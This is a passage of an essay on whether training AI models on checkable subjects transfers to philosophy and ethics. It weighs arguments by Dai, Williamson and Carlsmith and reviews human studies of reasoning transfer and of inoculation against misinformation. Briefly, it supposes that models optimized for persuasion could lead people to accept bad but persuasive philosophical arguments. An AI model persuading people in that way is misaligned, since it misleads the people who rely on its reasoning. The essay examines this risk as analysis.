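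Williamson himself thinks that philosophers deal with errors worse than scientists do. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he argues that philosophers rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail. For example, people often weigh reasons by adding them up, and go wrong when the reasons interact. Because everyone uses the same shortcut, they can all find the wrong verdict compelling. Philosophers then treat it as a counterexample and complicate a good theory to fit it. Scientists call this overfitting, and they learned to avoid it because overfitted models predict new data poorly.

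Williamson's remedy is for philosophers to value simplicity more, as scientists do. This would transfer a lesson from checkable subjects to uncheckable ones. In any subject, a theory that fits all the data is wrong if some of the data are wrong. But that doesn't settle how much fit to give up for simplicity. Scientists can decide this by testing a model on data they held back. If a philosopher held back some moral verdicts, the same shortcuts would probably have distorted those as well.

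### Dai on what nobody can yet explain

Dai's main argument against relying on transfer is that nobody has an explicit account of how philosophy works, as people do for mathematics and science. He thinks those accounts help us make progress in both fields and build AI that is good at them. He concludes that we should be suspicious of any claim that the same AI methods will work equally well for philosophy.

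In a comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Dai cites logic and set theory as the account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction as the account of science. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Dai calls both accounts far from perfect, but says that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He asks why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand it so much less well.

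An explicit account of philosophy may not be necessary. Mathematicians proved theorems for two thousand years before logicians wrote down the rules they were following. Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly, and developers don't use it to train models to do science. They mostly need a way to recognize good answers. An account of philosophy would help provide one, but so would an answer key. Dai's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that people couldn't tell whether transfer had worked than to the claim that transfer would fail.

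Dai develops the point about recognition in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image models at the time often drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai noted that philosophy has several of the same difficulties, since good examples are scarce and make up little of the training data. But people can take more photographs of hands, they understand how a hand is built, and they see at once when a picture is wrong, none of which is true of philosophy. Dai later reported that image models had become much better at hands, as one would expect from his comparison.

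A commenter asked why models wouldn't learn philosophy by default, through transfer from the existing literature and human ratings. The commenter expected that if models failed to learn it, people would notice and withhold power from them, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that developers will also optimize models for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Elsewhere Dai has written that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. If so, practice on other subjects alone would not produce resistance to misleading philosophical arguments.

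#### The three-part model

Dai's most detailed account of the difficulty is in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- **Proposing** new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **Evaluating** the ones already proposed.
- **Updating** a hidden state in light of past arguments, which changes how the person proposes and evaluates in future.

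Suppose a philosopher believes that only consequences matter, then reads about a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. She judges that it would be wrong for the surgeon to do this and writes a paper saying so. The paper records her argument and evaluation, but not that she now trusts simple principles a little less and will look for different objections next time.

Dai thought that machine learning might be able to evaluate arguments, because a model can learn from people's judgments of existing ones. He expected the other two activities, proposing and updating, to be very hard or impossible to capture. Proposing has too little good training data, and nobody can observe the hidden state involved in updating. Developers might be tempted to train only an evaluator and then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai saw some chance that this would go well, but no way to be confident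 of avoiding disaster if the other two activities were left out.

Part of this argument is out of date. Language models now readily propose philosophical arguments, whatever their quality, and reasoning models revise their approach as they work through a problem. Mathematicians also have mental states that their papers don't record, yet models learned to prove theorems without copying them. Reinforcement learning can reward any process that reaches the right answer, even if no human thinks that way. But in mathematics a proof checker can confirm that such a process works, and unverifiable fields have no equivalent.

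This leaves Dai's other worry, that nobody could tell whether a copy of philosophical reasoning was good enough. He compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its answer forever. Even if the computer settles on the right answer, an observer can never tell whether its current answer is final. Likewise, a model might agree with philosophers on every argument so far and disagree with them later.

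A commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning that developers had held back. If better models kept agreeing, people could become more confident in them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on classes of problems that nobody had yet thought to test.

#### Long arguments without feedback

In the discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), another commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and recommended building companies and institutions as a way to become less confused. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and the commenter mentioned practical decisions and their own values.

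The point about long chains also suggests how training on checkable problems could help. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and each step has an independent 97% chance of being sound. The argument then has a 54% chance of containing no mistake. If practice in mathematics raised the figure for each step to 99.5%, and the improvement carried over, the chance would rise to 90%. That would be a large gain in any subject that relies on long arguments, including philosophy, though it would not make the premises more reliable.

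### Consistent reasoning from wrong starting points

Good reasoning can show people that their beliefs conflict, but not always which belief to give up. Someone who thinks that only members of their own nation matter morally can apply this principle to every case without contradicting themselves. If the principle is wrong, better logic would make them more consistent without correcting it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a similar worry about Williamson's method. If philosophers start from intuitions and look for the best explanation of them, the resulting theory may be no more reliable than the intuitions. In *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology*, Williamson (2019) answered that "intuition" is too unclear a term for the objection, since it covers most human judgments, and that philosophers can draw on everything people know, including science.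 But he criticized the popular idea that philosophers should simply adjust principles and judgments until they fit together (reflective equilibrium). In his view, this leaves out where the evidence comes from, like an account of science that never mentions observation.

How much coherence helps depends on how accurate and independent the starting judgments are. Suppose nine judgments bear on a principle and a careful reasoner goes with the majority. If the judgments are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 27% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judgment. And if all nine come from one mental shortcut, they amount to a single judgment, even if they cover different cases.

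Practice on checkable questions can reveal which intuitions about them are unreliable. For example, a forecaster can discover that a vivid risk seemed more likely than it was. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that whatever gives a model accurate intuitions on such questions might also give it accurate ones in philosophy. Transfer is most plausible for mistakes that have the same source in both domains, such as neglecting large numbers. It is less plausible for questions such as whether pleasure is the only thing of value, because no forecast depends on the answer.

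More time to think may not help a model that starts from mistakes that reflection does not expose. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) criticizes a similar assumption about humans, that they mainly need more time to reflect, and argues that the deeper problem is that humans themselves aren't safe.

### Carlsmith on ability, disposition and human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues that to do philosophy well, an AI needs both the capability to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do that kind rather than another. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default, since a system that is better than humans at everything is also better at philosophy. He is more concerned about the disposition, because a model may know how humans would extend a concept and still not extend it that way.

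The step about capability is close to true by definition, so it gives little reason to expect transfer from checkable training. It leaves open whether training on mathematics and forecasting would produce a system that is better at everything or at everything except philosophy. Carlsmith also notes that developers may want philosophical help from earlier models, which might need special training to provide it.

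Carlsmith expects trouble with disposition because some philosophy may be specific to humans. He thinks there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to the question of whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments, though we may still care that a model extends them in our way. Teaching a model to do so would be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it physics, which aliens might discover without sharing our culture.

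If Carlsmith is right about this, success on checkable questions could not select for that part of philosophy, because the human way of extending moral concepts and an alien way could lead to the same checkable answers, as with the rival rules in Shulman's plan. A model might learn the human way from human text, but that would be imitation, not transfer from checkable subjects. The objection does not apply to philosophical questions with an objective answer, such as whether an argument is valid.

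Carlsmith also compares ethics with other subjects that lack quick feedback. Nobody can yet check a forecast about the distant future, but developers can grade older forecasts and shorter-range ones. He sees no empirical feedback of this kind for ethics. Developers can therefore partly test transfer to long-range strategy in a way that they can't test transfer to ethics.

Asking people doesn't always get around the difficulty. Suppose the question is whether a way of presenting a choice would be manipulative, and the model can predict that people will answer yes to one wording of the question and no to another. Picking a wording already requires a view about manipulation. Carlsmith regards this as a case where mistakes could be catastrophic.

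He still thinks that training in logic, legal analysis and forecasting is plausibly quite relevant to philosophy, and that some good habits, such as preferring simple theories, may come from fields with more objective answers. He would combine such training with examples of excellent philosophy and expert evaluation. Dai objected that human ratings aren't safe when a superhuman model is optimizing for them. He also pointed out that philosophers disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong, which makes "human-like" an uncertain target.

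### Why success elsewhere doesn't settle the answer

Davidson's detector, described earlier, looks for features that are more common in misleading arguments. Suppose one such feature is an appeal to a single vivid case, and that on checkable questions it occurs in 30% of misleading arguments and 10% of sound ones. If half of all arguments are misleading, then among 1,000 arguments the feature appears in 150 misleading ones and 50 sound ones. The detector correctly assigns an argument with the feature a 75% chance of being misleading. Labels on checkable questions leave open whether that figure also holds for uncheckable ones.

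Ethics may be different, because philosophers routinely test principles with vivid cases. The table gives three possibilities, again assuming that half the arguments are misleading.

| If ethics is like this | Misleading arguments with the feature | Sound arguments with the feature | All arguments with the feature | Chance that an argument with the feature is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as checkable questions | 30% | 10% | 20% | 75% |
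| The feature is equally common in both | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| The pattern is reversed | 10% | 30% | 20% | 25% |

In all three cases the detector would report 75%. In the second case the feature is worthless as a warning sign, and in the third it indicates that the argument is sound. The detector would have passed every test on checkable questions, and there would be no labels in ethics to reveal the error. More labeled arguments about crime rates or medicine would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not show which case applies to ethics.

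Developers could count how often the feature appears in ethics even without labels. In the second case, they would find it in 30% of arguments instead of 20%. That should make them suspicious, because at the old rates it could happen only if every argument in ethics were misleading. In the reversed case, the feature appears in 20% of arguments, the same as on checkable questions, so the count would give no warning that the detector's judgments were backwards.

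To rely on the 75% figure in ethics, developers have to assume that the feature remains three times as common in misleading arguments as in sound ones. The rates themselves can change, since 15% and 5% would give the same figure. Developers also have to assume that misleading arguments are as common in ethics as in training, or know how much the share has changed.

The first assumption is easier to defend if people know why the feature is a bad sign, which is one benefit of Davidson's requirement that they understand every feature on the detector's list. For example, if a key word changes meaning halfway through an argument, the conclusion doesn't follow, whether the subject is chemistry or ethics. By contrast, a vivid case misleads people about crime rates because one crime may not be typical, but a philosopher can use a vivid case to refute a universal principle even if it isn't typical.

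Developers could also measure the ratio in many checkable subjects. If it held in all 20 subjects they tried, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 21/22 chance, or about 95%, that it holds in another subject from the same pool. That figure may not apply to ethics, which, unlike those subjects, has no answer key, because the lack of one might affect how people argue. For instance, writers may learn to avoid some misleading techniques in subjects where mistakes come to light but keep using them elsewhere.

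Some arguments in ethics contain a false factual claim or a contradiction. People can label these errors, and developers could use the labels to check whether the detector's warnings are accurate. This would be a closer test of how the detector performs in ethics than a test on chemistry, but it would leave out arguments whose only fault is a mistaken moral premise.

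## Experiments on teaching people general reasoning

Schools have long relied on the doctrine of formal discipline, which holds that studying a demanding subject, such as mathematics or Latin, trains the mind for other subjects. Plato recommended arithmetic to future statesmen partly for this reason. The Romans added grammar, medieval scholars added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988, *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*). The proposal to train language models on questions with checkable answers resembles this doctrine, which psychologists have been testing since the start of the twentieth century.

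### The case against formal discipline

The early evidence was discouraging. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested six people on one task, trained them on a similar one, then tested them again on the first. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate over a thousand or more trials, but nearly all of them improved less on other shapes than on rectangles.

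In a later paper in the series, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on other words. Transfer was again small. They concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. These elements could include habits. They thought one participant, who did improve on other shapes, had learned to correct for a constant error in their guesses, a correction that worked for a triangle as well as for a rectangle.

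Tests of six people judging areas and marking words are weak evidence about reasoning. Thorndike later studied school subjects by measuring how much pupils improved on an intelligence test over a year. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) reports that he found French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small gains, and arithmetic, geometry and algebra with gains barely above zero.

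Psychologists have disagreed about far transfer ever since, partly because they mean different things by it. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, describe nine dimensions along which a test can differ from training. Three concern what the person learned:

- whether it is a narrow procedure or a general principle
- whether the test measures speed, accuracy or choice of approach
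- whether the person has to remember the method unprompted

The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time since training, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the medium, such as speech or writing. When a student learns about sample size in a lecture and uses the idea minutes later on a written problem about cars, the subject changes but little else does. If the student uses it a year later in an argument with a friend, nearly everything about the setting changes. Barnett and Ceci therefore think it is misguided to give a single effect size for far transfer.

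### Having a method and noticing that it applies

People often fail to use a method they already have. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) demonstrated this with a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumor. A strong ray would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

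Before they saw the puzzle, some people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group would not, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. The story has nothing to do with medicine, but the same strategy solves the medical puzzle. In some conditions the experimenters also hinted that an earlier story might help, without explaining how.

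| What people had before the puzzle | Number of people | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story to reread, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorized stories including the fortress story, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The same three memorized stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Only the fortress story, memorized, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 people after a hint | 17 | 76% |

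The percentages include some partial solutions. The groups that memorized three stories remembered the fortress story equally well, so the difference between 92% and 20% can't be due to memory. Nearly everyone with the hint was able to adapt the general's plan, but most people without it failed to notice that the story was relevant. The 20% may overstate how many did notice, because two of the three successful people said they had not thought of using the stories.

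These groups were small, but the pattern is robust. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarize Gick and Holyoak's experiments, published in 1980 and 1983. About 10% of people solved the puzzle without a story, about 30% solved it after a story, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

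People can learn a method and still fail to notice when it applies, and this failure matters more where answers can't be checked. A student who forgets to apply a method to an algebra problem gets a wrong answer and can look for the reason, but someone who doesn't notice that a political argument rests on a tiny sample may never find out. A teacher can only hint at a connection they have already noticed, so hints are least available on questions that the teacher can't answer either.

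People can also carry over a bad idea. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, people first proposed their own ways to capture the fortress. Of those who suggested sending groups one after another down a single road, 42% later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. This doesn't work, because the healthy tissue gets as much radiation as the tumor. The instructions asked for every idea, including ones people later rejected, so some may have seen the mistake. People who read the fortress story, which gave them a better analogy, proposed fewer alternative solutions than people who read nothing.

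### Chess, music and memory training

Chess has clear rules and a definite result, so learning it is one of the closest human equivalents to training a model with an automatic check. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?*, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of more than 5,000 young people. Those who had chess lessons scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

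But the chess itself may not have caused the gain. Children who get any new activity and an enthusiastic teacher may try harder on the next test. Researchers can allow for this with an active control group, which spends the same time on something else, such as another game. Sala and Gobet found no study that assigned pupils at random and had both an active control group and a group that did nothing. John Jerrim and colleagues later ran a randomized trial of chess lessons in 100 English primary schools and found no benefit for mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

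*Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) found the same pattern with music across 54 studies and nearly 7,000 children. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations, but it was close to zero in studies with random assignment and active controls. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) disputed this in *Near and Far Transfer: Is Music Special?*, arguing from a reanalysis of the data that a small benefit remains, but even if they are right, music lessons are an inefficient way to teach reasoning.

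Children who practise working-memory tasks, which involve holding information in mind for a few seconds, get better at similar tasks. But when Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, the benefit for dissimilar tasks fell to about zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. This training should have had a better chance of transferring, because people use working memory in almost all reasoning.

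These results are evidence against the idea that any hard mental exercise strengthens a general ability. But chess lessons contain few rules that people could use elsewhere. Knowing when to give up a bishop for a knight, for example, doesn't help anyone judge a drug trial. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether teaching more widely useful rules would work.

### Teaching a statistical rule

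Richard Nisbett and his colleagues thought psychologists had given up on formal discipline too quickly. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is a better guide to a population than a small one. Some of the 347 participants read an explanation and watched the experimenter draw colored gumballs from an urn. Others studied three worked examples about everyday matters such as sport. A third group had both, and the training took about 25 minutes.

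The participants then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one, a pupil must choose between two colleges. His friends at one college like it and his friends at the other don't, but he got the opposite impressions on a short visit to each. Someone who reasons well statistically would point out that one visit is a small sample of life at a college. People with no training used statistical ideas in 42% of their answers, compared with 56% after the explanation, 54% after the examples and 64% after both. Among the answers that used statistical ideas, the share that used them correctly rose from 54% with no training to 71% with both the explanation and the examples.

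Another group read only a one-sentence statement of the law and a brief example. They used statistics in 44% of their answers, hardly more than people with no training. The training therefore did more than remind people to think about sample size, unlike the hint in the fortress experiment, which was only a reminder.

The training also helped with types of problem the students had not studied. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly divided 166 students into four groups. One group had no training. Each of the other three got the explanation plus examples of one type of problem: obviously random events such as lotteries, measurable performance such as sports results, or personal judgments such as which college to choose. Trained students used statistics in 72% to 81% of their answers, compared with 53% for untrained students. They did no better on the type of problem they had studied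 than on the other two.

The experimenters also checked whether training had simply made people complain about small samples everywhere, by including seven problems in which the sample was large enough. In the first experiment, training barely changed the error rate on four of these problems but raised it from about 10% to about 16% on the other three. So people had become somewhat more willing to use the rule where it didn't apply, but not enough to explain the whole improvement. An experiment on misleading arguments needs the same check.

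All of these people took the test straight after training, when the rule was fresh in their minds. Fong and colleagues warned that this probably made transfer between subjects look easier than it is. Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested people after a two-week delay in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*. People then did better on problems from the subject they had trained on than on problems from other subjects, but training still helped somewhat with the others.

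#### A test disguised as a telephone survey

A fourth experiment removed the classroom cues altogether. The experimenters randomly chose 193 men from an introductory statistics course and telephoned half in the first week and half in the last. The caller said she was conducting a survey about sport and asked, among other things, why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that an exceptional season usually involves some luck, which is unlikely to be as good again.

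In the first week of the course, 16% of students gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% in the last week. On a similar question about batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%. None of the students suspected that the call was connected with the course. Students were picked at random for the early call, so the difference can't be due to better students choosing statistics, although some weaker students may have dropped out by the last week.

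This is some of the best evidence that people can learn a rule in class and notice by themselves that it applies elsewhere. But after a full term, most students still missed the point about the rookie, and the course made no difference on two other questions. One asked whether the better squash player should prefer a longer tie-breaker, which also depends on sample size. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for the failure.

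### What students learn from a whole discipline

Two years of graduate school give people far more practice than a 25-minute lesson. Lehman and colleagues tested the reasoning of new graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and retested 206 of them two years later. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this defense. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar nearby cities.

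The 24 psychology students improved on questions like this by about 1.1 standard deviations (of the individual changes, calculated from the published test statistics), and the 87 medical students improved by about 0.3. Law and chemistry students showed no clear improvement. Psychology, medical and law students also got better at reasoning about "if … then" rules, by between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, but chemistry students did not.

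A general effect of studying something difficult does not easily explain this pattern. Psychologists and doctors learn to deal with small samples and tangled causes, while lawyers learn about permissions and obligations, often in the form "if you do this, you must do that". Chemists in their first two years mostly deal with causes that reliably produce their effects. All four groups improved slightly, and by similar amounts, on tests of verbal reasoning.

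Selection can't easily explain the pattern either. Lehman and colleagues tested the same students twice, so a difference in ability at the start wouldn't count as improvement. They also found no practice effect when they retested other students after a few weeks. But the students chose their own subjects, and those who chose psychology might have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning. The chemistry result comes from only 18 people, because many of the original group had left.

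Lehman and colleagues partly replicated the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, by comparing first-year and third-year students. Students in the social branches of psychology averaged 41% on statistics and research methods in the first year and 64% in the third. Students in the natural-science branches, such as physiological psychology, showed no improvement, and neither did chemistry students. Both groups of psychology students learn statistics, but those in the social branches spend more time applying it to everyday events. Each group had fewer than 20 students in each year.

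The results support Finnveden's suspicion that the skills used in technical fields may differ from those needed to understand politics and strategy. Chemistry is difficult and its answers are often easy to check, yet two years of it didn't measurably improve reasoning about the police chief. If developers choose training questions only because they have reliable answers, the training could likewise fail to improve reasoning about politics and strategy.

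#### Logic and mathematics

A logic course can have surprisingly little effect on how people reason, even though logic looks like the most general subject. In the Wason selection task, a standard reasoning test, people see four cards marked A, B, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Most people get this wrong. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

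Patricia Cheng and colleagues found in 1986 that neither a short training session in the relevant logic nor a whole logic course improved performance on the Wason selection task. About 60% of people solved a version with a permission rule, which requires meeting a condition before taking an action, compared with about 20% for the original version. Brief instruction about obligations also helped. Lehman and colleagues conclude that people learn best when a lesson improves a rule they already use in daily life.

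Attridge and Inglis tested whether studying mathematics changes logical reasoning even without lessons in logic. They recruited 124 pupils in England, aged about 16, who had chosen to study either mathematics or English literature, and retested 82 of them after a year. The test used abstract rules such as "if there is a T on the card, then there is a 7". The table shows how much more or less often the mathematics pupils accepted each inference at the end of the year.

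| Inference from the rule | Valid? | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| There is a T, so there is a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| There is no T, so there is no 7 | No | −0.61 |
| There is a 7, so there is a T | No | −0.47 |
| There is no 7, so there is no T | Yes | −0.45 |

The pupils got better at rejecting the two invalid inferences, but they also began to reject a valid one. Overall, their answers moved about 0.49 standard deviations closer to standard logic, although they moved further, by 0.88, toward a different reading in which the rule doesn't apply to cards without a T. Solving equations may encourage this reading, because pupils start from an assumption and work forward. The literature pupils didn't change significantly on any of the four.

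Changes in intelligence or in the tendency to stop and think did not explain the difference between the groups. But pupils chose their subjects, and those who chose mathematics started with higher scores on both measures. Attridge and Inglis adjusted for these scores but still warn that mathematics might not have the same effect on pupils forced to study it. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020) describes a second study in which English mathematics students also became less likely to accept the valid inference in the last row.

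Training on checkable problems changed how the pupils reasoned on a test they hadn't practised for, but did not always improve their reasoning. A test containing only invalid inferences would have shown a clear improvement.

### Critical thinking and philosophy

Courses in critical thinking try to teach general reasoning directly. In *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (2015), Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 effect sizes and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations on standardized tests. Discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring seemed to help. But the courses often teach skills similar to those on the tests, so some of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks.

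Students can also learn to draw argument maps, diagrams that show which claims support or oppose which others. In *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (2018), Simon Cullen and colleagues studied a 12-week seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers and got weekly individual feedback. They report that these students improved more than a comparison group on logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a single course.

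Cullen and colleagues also had graders mark essays without knowing who had taken the seminar. The seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher and showed a better understanding of the arguments they discussed. Writing an essay is much closer to the work that people want from an AI philosopher than answering multiple-choice questions is. However, the students weren't assigned at random, and the graders could judge only how well an essay handled its arguments, not whether its philosophical conclusion was true.

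Philosophy students do well on reasoning tests, but this could be because good reasoners choose philosophy. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2024) reviewed the earlier evidence, including research on philosophy lessons for children. In their own early work, Prinzing and Vazquez found clear selection effects. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy* that they found only "initial and suggestive evidence" that studying philosophy itself improves reasoning.

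*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) used records from more than 600,000 college graduates to compare majors on the LSAT, on the GRE (a test for admission to graduate school) and on a survey of intellectual habits. Students who chose philosophy already had stronger verbal abilities and were more curious and open-minded. Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for such differences and still found that philosophy majors did better than all other majors on verbal and logical reasoning and on the survey.

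A large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove selection bias. If students who choose philosophy enter college half a standard deviation better at verbal reasoning, and 80% of the variation in entrance scores reflects ability while the rest is noise, then comparing students with equal scores would still leave the philosophers 0.1 standard deviations ahead, even if they learned nothing from philosophy. Students who pick philosophy might also have improved faster in any subject. Adjusting for starting scores can't rule this out, but a trial that assigned students to subjects at random could.

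Even if studying philosophy accounts for the whole advantage, the transfer runs in the opposite direction from the one developers need. The students practised on questions without an answer key and then did well on tests that have one. The two kinds of question may share skills, which would support the proposal, but practice could still transfer in only one direction. Vazquez and Prinzing also note, in an article for general readers, that they can't tell from their measures whether graduates use their abilities to pursue truth or for personal gain. A better grasp of arguments could make someone better at misleading people too.

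### What predicts transfer in people

Transfer is more likely when people learn a principle than when they only get practice. According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), the best-established way to teach a principle is to have people compare two examples that differ on the surface but share a structure. Someone who compares the general's plan with a story about firefighters using several small hoses can see that the solution depends on convergence rather than on soldiers. In experiments with two stories, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people who described the shared principle better were more likely to solve the new problem.

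People applied the law of large numbers to new problems best when they had been given both the explanation and the examples, and the social psychologists had spent years applying such rules to ordinary events. Both findings suggest that developers should train models on many different subjects and ask them to state what the good solutions have in common. A model that only practises competition algebra is more like the chess pupils. The findings also suggest testing models after further training on other things, since people's learning looked more general immediately after training than two weeks later.

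But almost every test in these experiments had an answer key. Even the problem about choosing a college had one, because graders counted an answer as good if it used the law of large numbers correctly, so they didn't need to know which college would have made the pupil happier. Lehman and colleagues defined the correct answers to their reasoning tests by the consensus of experts in statistics and related fields. The experiments therefore tested whether people apply an accepted principle to a new subject, not whether they get closer to the truth where experts disagree about the principles themselves.

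A language model also differs from a student because it has already been trained on statistics textbooks, logic courses and a great deal of philosophy, so it is more likely to fail to use a method than to lack one. If training on checkable problems makes a model look for relevant methods more often, it could help in many subjects without teaching the model anything new. Developers might get much of the same benefit with less effort from a standing instruction, as Gick and Holyoak did with a hint.

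The human experiments are hard to repeat on language models because of the models' training data. Gick and Holyoak excluded a participant who already knew the answer to the radiation problem. Psychologists have discussed that problem since at least 1945, so its solution probably appears many times in a model's training data. To test whether a model can notice an analogy, an experimenter has to invent a new puzzle.

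## Experiments on training people against misleading arguments and bias

Knowing a sound rule doesn't necessarily protect people from someone who wants to mislead them. Psychologists have therefore tried teaching people to spot misleading techniques, or to correct a bias in their own thinking, using examples with known answers, and then tested them on new examples. These experiments are the closest human equivalent to Davidson's proposal.

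### Inoculation against misleading techniques

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people would resist persuasion better if they had already met a weakened form of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and gives a mild example of how. Early versions each defended a single belief. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that newer ones teach people to recognize techniques used in many fake stories, such as emotional language and fake experts. Someone who learns a technique from a story about vaccines might then notice it in a story about an election.

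The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. Players spread fake news and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They do this with six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed Bad News, published the first evaluation of the game in 2019. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five posts before and after playing. Their trust in the three false posts fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while their ratings of the two true posts barely changed. This trial had no control group. In *Good News about Bad News* (2020), Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden randomly assigned people to play Bad News or Tetris. Bad News lowered trust in false posts by 0.60 standard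 deviations. The test posts did not appear in the game, so players had learned more than how to recognize particular stories.

The researchers wrote the false posts themselves, which gave them a simple answer key. But according to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022), the researchers chose posts mainly because they used a technique, not because they were false, and some may be partly true. These tests are near the checkable end of the scale, but they mostly measure whether people notice a technique, which is different from knowing whether the claim is true.

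*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested separately whether people could identify emotional manipulation and whether they could tell true headlines from false ones. The five studies, with 7,286 people, used headlines based on real true and false stories and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

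The design may partly explain this. If manipulative wording was as common in the true headlines as in the false ones, noticing it didn't help people tell them apart. This can also happen outside an experiment, since reputable newspapers publish polarizing stories too. The video did help when Pennycook and colleagues also prompted people to think about accuracy, because people then believed more of the true headlines.

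### How long the protection lasts

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025) followed people for about a month after three kinds of inoculation. The table shows the benefit over a control group in standard deviations. The experiments measured different things, so the rows are not directly comparable.

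| Inoculation | What the test measured | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | Belief in the consensus after reading a misleading petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News | Distrust of false posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (not statistically significant) | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 |

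The text had a lasting effect, but it covered the same subject as the test, so it required little transfer. The correct answer was also unusually easy to check, because researchers can survey climate scientists and count how many agree. The game had to prepare people for many subjects, and its effect faded within days. The evidence on videos is less clear. Maertens and colleagues write in their summary that video training can work for a month, but in their discussion that its effect lost significance within two weeks.

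They also found that people who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better, and that memory mattered more than motivation. Some people who had seen the video later watched a second one. After 29 days, the benefit was 0.44 if the second video explained the technique again, but 0.26 if it only repeated the warning, which was hardly more than with no second video. So the protection seems to depend mostly on knowledge that people can forget, and less on a lasting habit of caution.

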